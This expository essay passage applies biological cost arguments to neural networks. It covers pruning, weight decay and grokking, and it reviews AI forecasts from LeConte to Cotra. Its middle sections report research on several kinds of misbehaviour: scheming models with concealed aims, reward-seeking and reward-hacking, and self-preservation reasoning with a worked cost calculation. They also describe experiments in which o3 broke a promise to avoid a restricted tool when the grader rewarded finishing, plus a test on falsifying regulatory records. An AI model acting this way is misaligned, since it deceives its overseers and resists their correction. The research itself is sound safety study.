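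A network can still lose an ability that it has stopped using. When developers train a network on one task and then only on another, it often gets much worse at the first, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Erden explains that the new training changes parameters that the old task relied on, regardless of how this affects the old task. Networks that are trained on both tasks together, or that continue to be trained on old examples, retain both abilities, so limited capacity isn't the cause. This resembles Jeffery's explanation of blind cavefish, in which changes that improved other senses damaged the eyes as a side effect. Catastrophic forgetting therefore doesn't show that the lost ability used too many resources.

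Engineers can test for idle parts by *pruning*, which means deleting connections from a trained network. In image-recognition networks of the 2010s, they could often delete around nine in ten connections, retrain the rest and get much the same accuracy. Gradient descent had left those connections in place, though some had probably been useful during training, since a large network is easier to train than a small one.

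Pruning a network may not reduce the electricity or memory it uses. If the deleted connections are scattered, a processor may still multiply by the zeros that replace them. To get the savings, engineers have to remove whole blocks or use hardware that can skip the zeros. Even when a part is clearly unnecessary, someone has to decide that removing it is worth the work.

### A charge for large parameters

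Developers often add a penalty called *weight decay*, which makes large parameters count against the network. If L is the loss on the training examples and P² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, training then reduces

L + ½αP²,

where α sets the size of the penalty. For a parameter with value θ, training stops when a further small increase would reduce L by exactly as much as it added to the penalty, αθ. This is the marginal rule from biology, with benefit and cost both measured in loss.

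This penalty shrinks idle parameters. In one common form of weight decay, with a decay setting of 1 and a step size of 0.001, an idle parameter loses 0.1% of its value at each step. It falls to 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.005% after 10,000.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these settings in an experiment that comes close to observing a network remove parts it doesn't need. They trained a small network, built like a language model, to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and withheld the rest.

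The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, because it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump, called *grokking*, didn't happen without weight decay or a similar penalty.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It represented each number as a rotation, combined the two rotations, and checked which answer matched the total. It did this at five different speeds of rotation, or frequencies, because their signals then reinforce one another for the right answer and mostly cancel for wrong ones. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

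The general method formed long before the network's sudden improvement on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the important frequencies, they found that this method improved steadily while the whole network was still failing on those pairs. The memorized answers were interfering with it. The sudden improvement came as weight decay removed them. Deleting what was left of them gave only a small gain, which suggests that weight decay had removed most but not all of them.

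*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases in networks that learned related mathematical operations. The sum of the squared parameters peaked at the end of memorization and fell as the general method formed, as expected if the penalty was driving the change.

### When memorizing is cheaper

Varma and colleagues turned this into a theory of competition between circuits. They call a circuit *efficient* if it gives confident answers with small parameters. A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for each new example, while a general method handles new examples without changing. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than the general method for a small training set and less efficient for a large one.

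Suppose that memorizing adds 1 unit of penalty per example, while a general method adds 1,000 units in all. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples. With 100 examples, memorizing incurs a tenth of the general method's penalty, and with 10,000 it incurs ten times as much. Doubling the strength of the penalty doubles both amounts, so the crossover stays at 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that the crossover in real networks would likewise depend on the circuits and not on the strength of the weight decay.

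They also predicted that a network could lose a general method it had learned. To test this, they took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a data set much smaller than the crossover size. Its accuracy on unseen examples collapsed, an effect they named *ungrokking*. Another network, trained on a data set near the crossover size, improved late in training but reached only 83% accuracy on unseen examples, apparently because it combined memorization with the general method.

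Ungrokking is the closest known parallel in a network to an animal losing its eyes because of the energy they use. The general method still gave correct answers on every remaining training example, but it disappeared because memorizing those examples gave the same answers with smaller parameters. An animal might similarly replace an organ with one that uses less energy and works as well where it lives. The animal would then do badly if its surroundings changed, as the network did on examples it had not memorized.

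Two features of weight decay limit the parallel. First, it penalizes the size of parameters, not the use of energy or computing. A parameter of 0.001 takes as much memory and arithmetic as a parameter of 10, so a circuit that is efficient in this sense may take no less energy or computing to run. Second, a single very small parameter adds almost nothing to the penalty, so a slightly useful one can remain at a small value, whereas even a poor eye needs a socket, nerves and a blood supply. In circuits with several layers, however, it can be more efficient to put all the strength into one circuit, and Varma and colleagues show that a weaker competitor may then either shrink or vanish.

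*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still explains grokking this way, as competition between circuits under weight decay. It also describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most fully shown how to track a mechanism before behaviour changes. The clearest evidence that training can remove circuits that don't help enough to offset the weight penalty therefore comes from small networks doing arithmetic. It is uncertain how many such circuits weight decay removes from a large language model.

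Karpathy told Patel that he thinks language models rely too heavily on memorized facts, and that he wants researchers to find ways to remove some of this knowledge while keeping the problem-solving methods. But remembering facts helps a model predict text, which improves its pre-training score. Developers who want to remove that knowledge have a goal that the score doesn't measure, which makes this a machine version of value discordance.

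### Predicting what a network will keep

A language model can learn chess from games in its training data even if hardly any of its users play. In an animal, a skill that needed its own brain tissue and was almost never used would probably shrink over many generations. Whether the model keeps its chess skill depends instead on what its developers do.

If developers keep chess games in a model's training data, chess skill reduces the loss and should survive even with weight decay. If they remove the games and continue training, weight decay may weaken the skill, or other learning may overwrite it. If neither happens, the skill stays. If developers want a smaller model that runs on phones, they may prune the model or train a new one, and chess is a reasonable guess for a skill that will get worse. That last prediction is a real cost argument, but it rests on the developers' costs and the phone's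 limited memory.

The same reasoning applies to a drive or a concealed aim. If it never changes the answers that developers score, ordinary training has no penalty that would remove it, so its uselessness is a poor reason to expect it to disappear. To predict its disappearance with a cost argument, someone would have to identify a penalty it increases, a useful circuit it competes with, or a developer who would notice it and pay to remove it.

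## Whether artificial minds will have the drives that evolution paid for

An animal's drives, like its organs, have disadvantages. A deer that bolts at every noise loses feeding time, and a stag that fights for mates risks injury. Such drives presumably lasted because, on average, they increased the number of surviving offspring despite these disadvantages. Several writers have used this history to predict what artificial minds will want, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

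### Drives that machines never needed

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and, like horns, does not create a drive to dominate. People confuse intelligence with that drive, they say, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and therefore reproduce. Natural selection built goals such as survival into animals as instincts. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and people can give them any goals.

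Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

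Comparing clever animals supports the conclusion about dominance, but not the one about survival. Clever animals differ in how much they seek dominance, and they seem to seek it where it leads to mating. But they all try to stay alive, so comparing them can't show whether a clever machine would.

The argument that artificial minds will lack animal drives starts from drives whose benefits to animals are fairly clear, which makes it stronger in one respect than an inference from a missing organ. It also doesn't depend on training removing any drives, because a new network starts from random numbers and has none. But it holds only if nothing except competition to reproduce would give a machine these drives. Language models make that doubtful, because they learn from text by people who fear death and care about status, and could pick up some of the same behaviour from it.

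### Competition as selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems are already under natural selection. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin, who co-wrote the *Spandrels* paper, set out in 1970. The conditions, which don't require cells or DNA, are that individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents.

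*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) explains how AI meets the conditions for natural selection. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another. GPT-3.5 descends from GPT-3, which descends from GPT-2. The companies with the best systems prosper, and the others fall behind.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves when it helps relatives or others return the favour, and he doubts either condition would hold for AI systems far more capable than people. Companies and governments would hand decisions to whichever systems helped them beat their rivals, and he expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking. Developers can replace software much faster than animals breed, so such traits could spread quickly.

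*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, describes how selection could act on whole countries. In its example, AI systems run two countries whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second becomes stronger and may eventually take over the first. According to the piece, AI may have no desire of its own to dominate, but the people working with it certainly do.

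### How Darwinian AI development is

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how far a separate set of cells handles reproduction, how gradually fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

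Typical animal populations score high on all these dimensions, but many cases are marginal. Empires compete and expand without having offspring. Computer viruses copy themselves, and the most infectious spread furthest, but most never mutate.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with typical evolution on further dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
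| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely changes that designers choose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many systems, as developers borrow ideas |
| What guides selection | No foresight | Developers and others who can predict some of the results |

Copying accuracy shows why the source of variation matters. Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA copied. At that rate, copying the three billion letters of human DNA would produce about one error in three copies. A computer can copy a network without errors, so most variation among AI systems has to come from elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether this variation would come from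 copying errors or from designers.

Borrowing also weakens selection. In animals, a selfish trait can spread along with a useful one if both occur in the same successful family. But a developer can copy the method that made a rival's model good at programming without copying the model's other traits.

Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers have some understanding of how a change will affect a system, so they can make large changes deliberately and reject the ones they don't want. This would still be true if AI systems designed their successors, although the preferences guiding those choices might no longer be human.

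### Dogs, airlines and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich's closest comparison is with domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because their breeders wanted that. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

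Domestication hasn't removed every wild trait. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite occasionally, and cattle and pigs struggle when someone tries to slaughter them. Boudry takes this as a sign of how deep an animal's instincts go. Developers of a new network might have an easier job because it starts with no evolved instincts, but a model trained on human writing may pick up some of ours.

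Boudry also argues that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Public fear of radiation also helped make nuclear power safer. Boudry argues that even rival governments want powerful systems that obey them, and would gain nothing from one that turned on its makers.

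These examples work best for dangers that customers can see, such as plane crashes, after which passengers can switch to another airline. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which Darwin contrasted with nature's power to act on every internal organ. Developers can select against rude or dangerous answers, as breeders select against biting, but it is much harder to select against an aim that hasn't yet affected a system's behaviour.

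Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent systems reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, selection could favour those that were best at dominating rivals and resisting shutdown. They call this "going feral". Boudry gives an imaginary example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that makes them, and the winners build the next generation. Boudry sees no sign that AI development will head that way soon. He says the work made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously and Friederich take them less seriously, though Friederich still worries about other scenarios.

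### Self-preservation as a means

A machine might protect itself even if nothing like natural selection had ever shaped it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Boudry quotes, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, and more resources usually help too. This idea, known as *instrumental convergence*, goes back to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. According to Boudry and Friederich, Omohundro expected AI systems to have a strong drive towards self-preservation unless their designers deliberately prevented it. They leave the argument outside the scope of their paper.

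The argument can be written as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let V be the value a system places on achieving its goal, p the chance of success if it keeps running, and q the chance if someone switches it off. Staying on is then worth

(p − q) × V

to the system, and protecting itself makes sense if that costs less. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of fetching the coffee. If nobody else would fetch it, q is zero, and switching the robot off loses almost the whole value of the goal. If a second robot would take over with a 94% chance of success, staying on adds only one percentage point, and hardly any effort to protect itself would be worthwhile.

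The strength of a system's drive to keep running depends on its goal and on who else would pursue it. A system has a much stronger reason to keep running if it has a long-term goal that no one else would pursue than if it has a short task. Omohundro's exception for deliberate design matters because designers can also try to build systems that give weight to a person's decision to stop them.

Zador and LeCun say intelligence can serve any goal, and instrumental convergence starts from the same idea. So a machine without an animal's fear of death can still have a practical reason to avoid being switched off. Boudry instead objects that talk of AI "goals" is misleading and that an intelligent system could sit idle. That is possible, but developers now sell agents that work through long tasks, and they behave much more as if they had goals than a program that answers one question at a time. However,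 a goal that ends with the task gives far less reason for self-preservation than a lasting one.

### A concealed aim as an unneeded organ

Some researchers worry about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves a different aim later. An argument from cost offers some reassurance. A schemer has to work out that doing the task serves its real aim, a step that a model aiming only to do the task can skip. If that extra reasoning brings no extra reward, training might remove it, much as evolution can remove the eyes of animals that live in dark caves.

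The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He distinguishes several kinds of extra reasoning that scheming might need, starting with the decision to play along with training. In one rough illustration, this reasoning uses about 0.1% of the computation that could otherwise go towards getting reward.

The size of this share limits how strongly training can select against the extra reasoning. A young tetra uses 15% of its resting metabolism for vision, a share 150 times as large. An ordinary network also does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so dropping the extra reasoning would save no electricity. It would free some capacity, but that would improve the score only if the network could use it well.

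If the model writes out its reasoning, developers can penalize length during training. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words per task, ten of which concern its concealed aim. It gets one point for a correct answer and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 words, so the ten words lower its score by 0.0001 points. If it gets half its answers right, its score varies so much by chance that training would need about 25 million attempts before the random error in the average was as small as this penalty. Training might still remove the words eventually, but if they led to one extra correct answer in 1,000 tasks, the gain would be ten times the penalty.

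For this reason, Carlsmith asks whether the cost of scheming is larger than a possible saving it brings, rather than considering the absolute cost alone. Many different long-term aims would give a model a reason to behave well in training, so a schemer's aim could be one that is very simple for the network to represent. Wanting exactly what the developers want might be more complicated. If training finds simpler aims more easily, it could favour scheming even though scheming takes more reasoning.

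Carlsmith tentatively thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler aim, so this comparison counts against scheming. He admits that nobody has good estimates of either. The disadvantage could also be smaller in a model that does the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or that remembers its decision instead of making it again at every step. The second exception may apply to models that write long chains of reasoning, because they can refer back to their earlier conclusions.

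Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* comes closest to comparing part of a network to an organ. A schemer needs some way to stop seeking reward when reward no longer serves its long-term aim. If training never uses the part of the network responsible for stopping, that part might "atrophy". Like any idle part, it would atrophy only through weight decay or interference from other learning.

Even successful atrophy might not leave a model with the aims its developers intended. Redwood Research expects it to leave a *fitness-seeker* instead, a model that pursues reward, or its own continued use, as an end in itself. Such a model needs less computation than a schemer because it doesn't have to reason about how reward serves a hidden aim.

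### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Recent experiments have looked for this alternative. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high score and acting on it, whereas *reward-hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that learned to spin its boat in circles. It hacked its reward without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeker may do exactly what its developers want whenever it predicts that the grader will reward that.

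This makes reward-seeking hard to detect by watching a model work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They described fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. For each party's preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.

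Let f be one of the two styles. The measure of reward-seeking is then

(how often the first copy uses f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (how often the second copy uses f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

The score is large and positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. In the documents, users always have the opposite preference to the grader, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might attribute it to users too. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show an AI system responding, so the model has no responses to imitate.

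Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The model's preferences between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so training had not just made it more obedient to everyone.

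Another test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made later training look like an improvement. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory records.

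The team also checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party each time. Redwood Research had trained another version of the model to reward-hack, and it scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

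These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency nobody asked for, at least in o3, so this is another case of value discordance in a machine. But the tendency may not appear in every model. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

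The results also don't refute the argument that training removes unneeded reasoning. Thinking about the grader can raise a model's score, so it can be worth the computation it uses, whereas a further aim behind that thinking may not raise the score any more. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or for some other purpose, so we can't tell from their test whether o3 had such an aim.

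### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Evolutionary biologists use mathematics to work out how quickly a trait spreads, and researchers have started to do the same for reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's behaviour, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team verified it on several training set-ups.

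A standard equation from evolutionary biology gives the basic idea of selection. Suppose a model shows some trait in a fraction p of its attempts. If those attempts score r₁ on average and the others score r₀, then in the simplest case p changes at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

The trait spreads if it is associated with higher scores, but it spreads slowly while it is rare, because training has few examples of it to reinforce. If r₁ − r₀ is 0.1, the expression equals about 0.001 when p is 1% and 0.025 when p is 50%.

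*Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Variety could matter because a model can also score well by learning a separate trick for each task. If developers run 1,000 attempts on one task, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn that task's trick, but if they spread the attempts over 100 tasks, it gets only ten chances to learn each trick. A general strategy such as reward-seeking can benefit from practice on every task. If an attempt on one task helps the strategy a fifth as much on another, then on each task the strategy gets the equivalent of 208 attempts (10 on that task plus a fifth of the 990 on others), about 20 times the practice that the trick gets.

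*Physics of RL* reports simulations in which reward-seeking needs more varied training to take over if it is rarer at the start. This holds only if reward-seeking improves scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate tricks do. A model that learns every trick can do perfectly well without ever reasoning about its grader.

The toy model ignores penalties for long reasoning, and one commenter asked for a cost term. If reward-seeking is a single general strategy that achieves the same scores as hundreds of separate skills, it may take less of the network's capacity, just as a general method of addition becomes more efficient than memorizing once there are enough examples. If reward-seeking still needs every separate skill, it takes extra capacity and may not be worth learning. Cost arguments can therefore support predicting either that a network will learn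 reward-seeking or that it won't, depending on whether reward-seeking replaces other skills or is added to them.

A strategy that works across many tasks also needn't be selfish. Arithmetic is useful almost everywhere, as the commenter pointed out, and telling the truth may be too. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage beneficial traits, behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. This supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, since the developers chose the traits and got more of them. But a reward-seeking model could also score well on a benchmark if it expected good behaviour to be rewarded there, so the results are stronger evidence that behaviour improved than of why it did.

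## How predictions drawn from biology have fared

People have long used animals to predict what machines can do, and enough time has passed to check several of these predictions. The clearest early example is about flight.

### The heaviest animal that can fly

In 1888 the American geologist Joseph LeConte argued in *The Problem of a Flying Machine*, published in Popular Science Monthly, that nobody could build a machine to carry a person through the air under its own power. He put the weight limit for a flying animal at about 50 pounds, reasoning that no heavier one had evolved despite the ages available. He also thought that no engine would be as effective as an animal's body. A flying machine with its fuel and operator would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, so he concluded that it was physically impossible.

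This is the argument from biological cost applied to heavy flying bodies, and LeConte was largely right about the animals. Muscle turns roughly a fifth of the energy in food into work. A typical steam engine of the 1880s turned less than a tenth of the energy in coal into work, and it also had to carry a boiler and water.

Flying animals do face a weight limit. Imagine birds of the same shape but different mass, m. A heavier bird has less wing area for its weight, so it must fly faster to stay up, and the power it needs grows roughly as m^(7/6). Its muscles deliver power each time they contract, but longer wings beat more slowly, so the power available grows only as about m^(2/3). The ratio of available power to needed power therefore changes as

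m^(2/3) / m^(7/6) = m^(−1/2).

If a 1-kilogram bird can produce four times the power it needs, a 16-kilogram bird of the same shape can produce just enough. The heaviest flying birds today seldom exceed 20 kilograms (44 pounds). But LeConte's figure was probably too low for animals in general, since many palaeontologists think the pterosaur *Quetzalcoatlus* weighed more than 200 kilograms and could fly.

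LeConte wrongly extended the limit to engines. A propeller can spin just as fast on a large aircraft as on a small one, so the rule about slower wingbeats doesn't apply to it. His forecast failed within 16 years, when the Wright brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903 in a machine that weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. Its engine weighed about 180 pounds and produced 12 horsepower, or some 110 watts per kilogram, close to what a bird's flight muscle can sustain. By about 1940, aircraft engines produced around ten times as much power for their weight.

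### Whether aircraft outdo birds

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel relies on a stricter standard than LeConte's when he denies that aircraft ever strongly surpassed animals. By his figures, a Boeing 747 Large Cargo Freighter weighs at most just under twice as much at take-off as it does empty, and a harpy eagle can carry a load of over 75% of its own weight. The freighter therefore lifts nearly its own weight in cargo and fuel, only a little more for its weight than the eagle, which can also snatch its load from a mountainside.

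One of his readers replied that this comparison favours small fliers. Small animals and machines are stronger for their weight than large ones because of how materials behave at different sizes, not because they are better designed. An ant enlarged a thousand times could not lift 20 times its own weight, and another reader added that gravity would crush it. A ratio that makes the eagle and the freighter look similar therefore does not account for how much harder the freighter's task is.

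Other measures give different results. An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, roughly eight times as fast as a swift in level flight. A bird is far more manoeuvrable and can land on a branch. The energy comparison depends on what counts as the load. By a rough calculation, a long-distance migrating bird and a full airliner both use about 2 kilojoules to move each kilogram of their total weight one kilometre. But most of the airliner's weight is structure and fuel, so it uses several times that much energy per kilogram of passengers and luggage.

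Kruel's claim is most convincing for the dragonfly. He reasonably doubted that engineers could design an artificial dragonfly that outflew real ones of the same size. LeConte had made the much bolder claim that nobody could build a useful flying machine. Engineers did not have to match the dragonfly to build aircraft that could cross the Atlantic.

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution tends to make things complex, mysterious and efficient even when a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. He therefore rejects the common argument that powerful AI must be far off because the brain has these qualities. Even if powerful AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of his brain, he writes, his brain would still look as it does. The brain's intricacy is about equally likely whether AI is easy or hard to build, so it is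 almost no evidence either way.

Kokotajlo describes his opinions as strong but lightly held. His argument removes a reason to think AI is hard without giving much reason to think it is easy. Some things in nature have no known simple substitute. For example, a bacterium can copy itself from sugar and a few salts, but no engineer has built a machine that does anything similar.

### What the critics expected of AI

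Kruel also asked in 2011 why no learning algorithm had taught itself to play chess well from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so six years later. It started with random play, improved by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, without losing any of the 100 games in their first match.

Kruel had asked the question to support a broader point, that a mind learns by interacting with its surroundings and has to wait for them to respond. AlphaZero fits this point because it learned from about 44 million games against itself, which would take a person 12,000 years at ten games a day. But Kruel missed that a computer can simulate the surroundings itself for a task like chess, though not easily for tasks like persuading a stranger or running a factory.

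Kruel's forecast of how AI would develop did worse. He expected engineers to spend a long time improving separate expert systems, but the greatest recent advances came from training single models on very broad data. He was more accurate about hardware. He thought an AI without advanced nanotechnology would have to get its computing power slowly, through the existing economy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications by a research group that tracks AI, reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI processors called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Kruel was right that the hardware would come from industry, though he might not have expected industry to expand so fast.

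In a 2017 essay, Kelly described intelligence as having many dimensions and asked why humans could not already be at the maximum. AI systems have since solved open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so humans were not at the maximum in at least one dimension, mathematics.

Mathematical research is a much broader skill than arithmetic, which weakens a reply Kelly might make, that calculators also exceed people in one dimension. AI has also improved at other long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable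 answers. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Kelly's other forecast, that no one entity will outdo people at everything they do, still stands. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

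METR's result and Epoch AI's are compatible. A model that finishes a day-long task half the time may still rarely produce a report that needs no correction. If a report takes 20 separate judgements and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. A model can also test its work and try again when a software task has a checkable answer, which is harder to do when the task is to decide what matters in a set of data.

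Epoch AI's study also supports Kelly's view that one scale cannot capture intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, but on the real work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. These scores show what models could do in November 2026. They are not evidence of a limit on what models can achieve, and they may soon be out of date because horizons are doubling so quickly.

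Hoel has conceded the point about single agents, but his other forecasts are harder to judge. Nothing has refuted his view that true superintelligence is impossible, but if "superintelligence" means omniscience, nothing could, because a machine could outperform every human scientist and still not know everything.

### Counting the brain's operations

Other forecasters have predicted when machines will match people by estimating how many calculations a brain performs and then working out when engineers will have that much computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a short history of the method.

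| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | About 2050 |

Moravec, a roboticist, studied the retina because scientists understood its computations better than those of other parts of the brain. He scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew how to program such a computer to think. Kurzweil later put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure.

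Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to correct this weakness by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run one. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

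Her lowest estimate uses a human lifetime. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, then growing up takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra thought engineers would need about a thousand times more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Her colleague Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the technologies tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times more costly to make, but only 10 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. Cotra considered lifetime learning more like manufacturing a machine than running one. Existing programs also needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes.

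Her highest estimate counts all the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Tiny worms called nematodes account for much of it because they are so numerous. With 10^21 animals alive at a time, each performing 10^4 FLOP a second, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra relied most on three estimates in between, which combine the brain with what researchers had learned about training neural networks. They use

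training computation = F × H × N,

where F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, N is the number of training examples, and H is how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change made the model better. Cotra called H the *effective horizon length*. She set F at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and derived N from the size of the network. H was her greatest uncertainty. Completing a sentence gives feedback within a second or so, but learning to run a company might require waiting years to see how each decision turned out. With 10^14 examples, a one-second horizon gives 10^30 FLOP, and a one-day horizon gives almost 10^35.

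Another estimate assumes that the model needs only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (750 million), but learns over horizons of years. Cotra then gave each estimate a probability.

| Anchor | Approximate FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning, after adjustment | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium or long horizon | Up to 10^38 | 45% |
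| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

These figures assume 2020 methods. To turn them into dates, Cotra forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

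Cotra's report assumes that the amount of computation evolution used to produce a mind, or a child uses to develop one, is a rough guide to how much engineers will need. That assumption is close to premise 3. But unlike the argument about missing organs, Cotra never infers that machines will lack something because animals do.

### Twenty watts

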